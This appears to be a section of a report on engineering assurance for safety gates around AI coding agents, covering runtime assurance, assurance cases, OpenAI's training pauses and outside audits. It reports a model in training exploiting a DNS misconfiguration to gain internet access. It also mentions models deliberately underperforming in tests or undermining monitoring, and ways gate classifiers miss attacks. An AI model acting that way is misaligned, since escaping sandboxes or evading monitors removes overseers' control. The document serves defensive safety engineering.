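| Harness or judge model | Planted faults and known answers, plus a rerun of the last accepted gate |

The rerun of the old gate in the last row shows whether a difference in results comes from the new gate or from the harness. If the old gate's results also change, the harness has changed the measurement, and the new gate may be no better or worse than the old one.

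Some risks grow even when the team neither makes nor notices a change, so a time limit should supplement these events. OpenAI uses both kinds of trigger for its safety reports on frontier models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It has also committed to reconsidering the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

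Urgent repairs need a shorter test process. If an attacker is exploiting a flaw and the new rule only blocks more calls, a team can test the rule and a sample of ordinary work, release the rule, and then run the remaining tests. A change that permits more calls should never be released this way.

### Runtime assurance and the safe fallback

The practices so far produce evidence before release. In runtime assurance, engineers accept that they cannot verify a complex component and use something simpler to control it during operation. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them.

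The monitor works with a recovery region R, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. In each cycle it applies one rule:

**pass the complex controller's command only if every state it could lead to lies in R**

Otherwise the simple controller takes over and, by design, keeps the system in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays there, whatever the complex controller proposes. The design appeals to people who want to contain a language model because the proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works.

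For the coding agent, the model is the complex component, the gate is the monitor and "block" is the fallback. The match is imperfect. In Simplex, the monitor can calculate the effect of a command because engineers have a model of the aircraft or plant, but a gate that receives "run this script" usually has no such model. A classifier is also neither simple nor verified, so the guarantee covers only the rule layer's decisions.

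#### Does an agent have a safe state?

A coding agent is usually more like a chemical plant, which can often shut down safely, than an aircraft, which cannot simply stop in flight. If the agent stops before editing a file, the file stays unchanged.

Stopping in the middle of a task can be worse than continuing. An agent that stops after converting half of a database to a new format may leave an application unable to read either half. Background processes the agent started may also keep running after it stops.

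The recovery region suggests that the gate should check for a backup and a tested restore command before it allows the first step of a database migration. If the agent stops halfway, a fixed recovery program can run that command without calling the model. The gate has to let this program through even while it blocks everything else. No command can undo a sent email or a published password, so the check before the action is the only protection.

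The speed of a shutdown also matters. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of receiving an order. Building this control into the infrastructure that runs the models is sound design, because research projects don't each have to build their own off switch. But an agent that makes one call every two seconds could still make 17 more calls in those 35 seconds, and stopping it wouldn't undo them.

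#### Runtime Assurance Contracts

Zabolotnii extends the idea from physical states to an agent's authority. A Runtime Assurance Contract specifies what the agent may do, which components may do it, what evidence they need, and which person can take over by when. Before an action, the system checks a set of mandatory conditions, and every one of them has to pass:

**permit = (the policy selects "act") AND (every mandatory condition = 1)**

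The system blocks an action if any condition fails or is unknown. Depending on the cause, it then retries, switches to another component, asks a person, waits in a safe state or stops. In one of Zabolotnii's examples, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The system refreshes the list and then requires a qualified clinician's approval. If no clinician answers by the deadline, it postpones the order or stops. An approval lapses if the inputs, rules or components change before the action.

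The contract lets low confidence reduce an agent's authority but never lets high confidence replace a check. It also forbids learned components from authorising consequential actions. Claude Code's auto mode breaks this rule, because the classifier's verdict replaces the user's approval for many shell commands. In the one-line formula, the classifier can only veto.

The alternative to mandatory conditions is a weighted score, which lets good results in one area offset a failure in another. Zabolotnii cites an example from a vendor's documentation in which the system quarantines a message when its score reaches 0.6. An estimated 85% probability that the message requests login details adds only 0.38 to the score, so the message goes through if nothing else looks suspicious.

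Zabolotnii compared a weighted score with mandatory conditions on 174 constructed cases for coding agents. With the published example weights and threshold, the score allowed 56 of the 63 cases that required a block and all 24 that required a review. After tuning, it matched the mandatory conditions on every case. If each warning sign is either present or absent, and each appears alone in some case, the two methods agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single sign is then enough to block, as it is under mandatory conditions. If a sign's weight is below the threshold, the score allows the case in which only that sign appears.

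Neither rule helps when the gate has no check for a danger. A model from another vendor wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gate. On these, the mandatory conditions and the tuned score each allowed 35 of 79 harmful actions (44%). This is the paper's most informative result and a good argument for having outsiders write test cases. In a final set of 24 invented episodes, the contract matched the judges' verdicts on all 72 attempted actions, but so did a separately built alternative that also tracked the agent's state. All the cases are synthetic, and Zabolotnii does not claim they are evidence of safety in deployment.

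### An assurance case for the coding agent's gate

Before release, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and an assurance case (or safety case) sets out the reasoning for that judgement. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, an argument linking the two, and any remaining doubts. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams the links between goals, arguments and evidence.

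For the coding agent's gate, with invented results, the main claim could read:

> Gate build 121 with classifier 5.1 keeps the risk of L1 (outsiders obtaining confidential code or passwords) acceptably low when employees use the coding agent in the standard sandbox. This claim lapses when any item on the retest trigger list changes.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
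| The requirements cover the ways in which data could leave | The team derived them from a hazard analysis of the agent, gate and mirror | R1, version 3; hazard log | The analysts may have missed a route |
| The gate enforces R1 | The tests cover every combination of the five facts and each known way to hide a destination | 32 of 32 combinations correct; T1 to T6 and five dependency cases passed | The gate relies on the mirror's own report of where it will connect |
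| Every call passes through the gate | Each connection in the firewall's log should match a decision record | 1,197 connections matched; seven did not | The seven may be bypasses |
| The classifier stops leaks to approved hosts | A gate that misses 1% or more would rarely pass this many attacks | No misses in 299 independent attacks | An attacker can search for a miss |
| Auditors can reconstruct decisions | Recomputing a verdict tests the stored values | 50 of 50 sampled verdicts reproduced | The log lacks the data class, which 12 of 40 policies need |

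On this evidence, the gate should not be deployed. Seven unexplained connections contradict the third claim, and good results in the other rows cannot offset this. False reports from the mirror would matter less if a firewall behind it also enforces the approved list, and the case should record whether it does.

The argument column is easy to leave out because the evidence seems sufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues find this omission in a published case for a frontier model, which links test evidence directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Without an argument, a reviewer cannot ask whether the tests were hard enough or resembled real attacks.

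Someone must also have the authority to act on the case. In safety engineering, this is the risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. UK regulation expects risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an owner may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The gate's owner could accept the doubt about missing data classes for a month and set a date for the repair. The owner should sign the decision by name and should not be the manager whose launch depends on it.

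#### Critics of safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies have taken up the term "safety case". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on somebody else's model, although these companies often install the gates.

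Feakins and colleagues think that the literature on AI safety cases has borrowed the name but left out much of the method. It justifies safety cases by their record in other industries, but that justification works only if it also adopts the techniques that produced the record. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Most frontier AI cases instead defend a decision to deploy a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing unacceptable. The safety of an aircraft engine, by contrast, depends on engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on testing.

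They also criticise the focus on catastrophes, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A gate's hazard log should start with much smaller harms, such as a deleted branch or a leaked file, partly because small failures reveal the same weaknesses earlier.

The paper is persuasive about the missing life cycle, but it doesn't measure whether a fuller assurance case makes an AI system safer, and its own example is a sketch. Its advice is practical for gates. A team should open the assurance case when it writes R1 and update the case after every incident. A team that starts the case in release week will look for evidence to support a decision somebody has already made.

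### OpenAI's conditions for continuing training

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows several of these practices under pressure. Immediately afterwards, the company paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it then decided for each workload whether work could resume. The conditions included:

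- stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes or that could be compromised
- network barriers that hold even if an attacker takes over one workload or supporting service
- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol

The monitoring requirement covers every use of tools by Astra, the more capable model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The strictest security rules apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work, so in practice the rules are graded by how serious the consequences of a failure could be.

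On 20 September, a model in training found a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The episode shows that meeting a list of conditions does not rule out a flaw that nobody has listed, although the August conditions may have prevented other escapes.

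Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI models can soon match those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The procedure around the document may matter more than its format. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report on the guidelines, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the case, and the training team must reply. Senior research and safety leaders then review it, and each can veto the run. If a newly found weakness undermines the case, a prepared plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training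 AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the account to deployment, with several layers of safeguards at each stage of a model's life. By then the company had introduced a safety case process for training. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal experts recommends safeguards for deployment, management decides whether to accept the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A gate's team could adopt the dissenting report and the individual veto with little effort, and both are stronger than an advisory group that management can overrule.

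### Objections to the transfer

**Learned components have no complete specification.** DO-178C's links between code and requirements have no counterpart in a model's weights. European aviation regulators concede this in a report on neural networks, quoted by Zietsman, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's demands to the documents that govern an AI system, such as a system prompt or an agent's rules file, rather than to the system itself. A document doesn't vary between runs, so a reviewer can check whether it links each rule to a way of verifying it, states when it expires, and defines what counts as sufficient evidence. Zietsman finds that none of the main governance standards in nine regulated sectors requires all three of such documents.

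The proposal is useful for a gate's written policy and its classifier's prompt. If the prompt requires the classifier to respect the user's consent but doesn't define consent, a reviewer can notice this before any test. But a complete document doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Zietsman also promotes his own framework, PromptQ, as the solution, and the paper contains no experiment in which better documents led to safer behaviour.

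Aviation's failure rates describe faults, which do not search for weaknesses or adapt as attackers do. Partly for this reason, safety cases and security cases have developed as separate fields, as Feakins and colleagues point out. A gate needs both in one document, which has to specify the adversary. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases do this by assuming that developers cannot rule out a model that deliberately underperforms in tests or undermines its monitoring. If a gate's team makes the same assumption, test results from a cooperative model are much weaker evidence.

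**Models change faster than they can be certified.** Certifying an aircraft takes years, but a provider may replace a model within weeks. Retest triggers reduce this problem because a new guarded model doesn't invalidate the proofs about the rule layer, and most of a gate's tests run automatically. Testing the classifier remains the bottleneck. If a full set of classifier tests and fresh attacks takes three weeks and a new version arrives every two weeks, the team has to skip some versions. That is reasonable, and OpenAI's pauses show that even a frontier developer can choose to slow down.

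**Paperwork can replace judgement.** Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what its writers already wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Gates face this danger because a template full of test results looks much the same whether or not anyone has thought about it. One sign of a working process is that it sometimes stops a release. If every case over two years has ended in approval, the organisation should plant a serious flaw in one and see whether a reviewer finds it.

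These objections matter more for the classifier than for the rest of the gate. Independent checks, version control and graded rigour carry over almost unchanged to the rule layer, the harness and the log. Applied to the classifier, these practices make the measurements more trustworthy, but they cannot lower a miss rate of several percent to the level aviation expects. An assurance case should therefore rely on the classifier only where the organisation could tolerate its measured failures.

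### Whether outside auditors would examine a gate

Aviation also has an authority that can refuse approval, which a company cannot replicate on its own. No comparable authority exists for AI safety gates. OpenAI has proposed international technical standards for frontier models, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend them as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval. By December, OpenAI was proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but it did not specify who would enforce this.

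It is uncertain whether auditors under the Illinois measure SB 315 would examine a gate, since that depends on what they have to audit. If they check a frontier developer against its own safety framework, they will examine a gate only if the framework relies on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns catastrophic and systemic risks from models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. An audit with that scope would hardly cover a gate that keeps a coding agent from deleting a customer's branch, and it would probably exclude a gate that another company built around the model.

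The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor of internal controls could ask for a gate's test results and decision records, but a commitment to have controls does not require a company to have an outsider attack those controls.

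The first assessments that OpenAI links to the accord come closer. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Among other things, they will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. This work could test the safeguards around OpenAI's own agents, but the initial assessments focus on training and internal use, so customers cannot treat them as an audit of the gate in a product. thezvi also considers the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

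An organisation that wants an outside opinion on its gate must therefore usually commission one. The contract should let the auditor run new attacks on the exact version in use, compare the gate's log with independent network logs, and read both the claims and the doubts in the assurance case. A clause in Apollo's terms is worth copying. It lets OpenAI remove confidential information from the published reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and it lets Apollo explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
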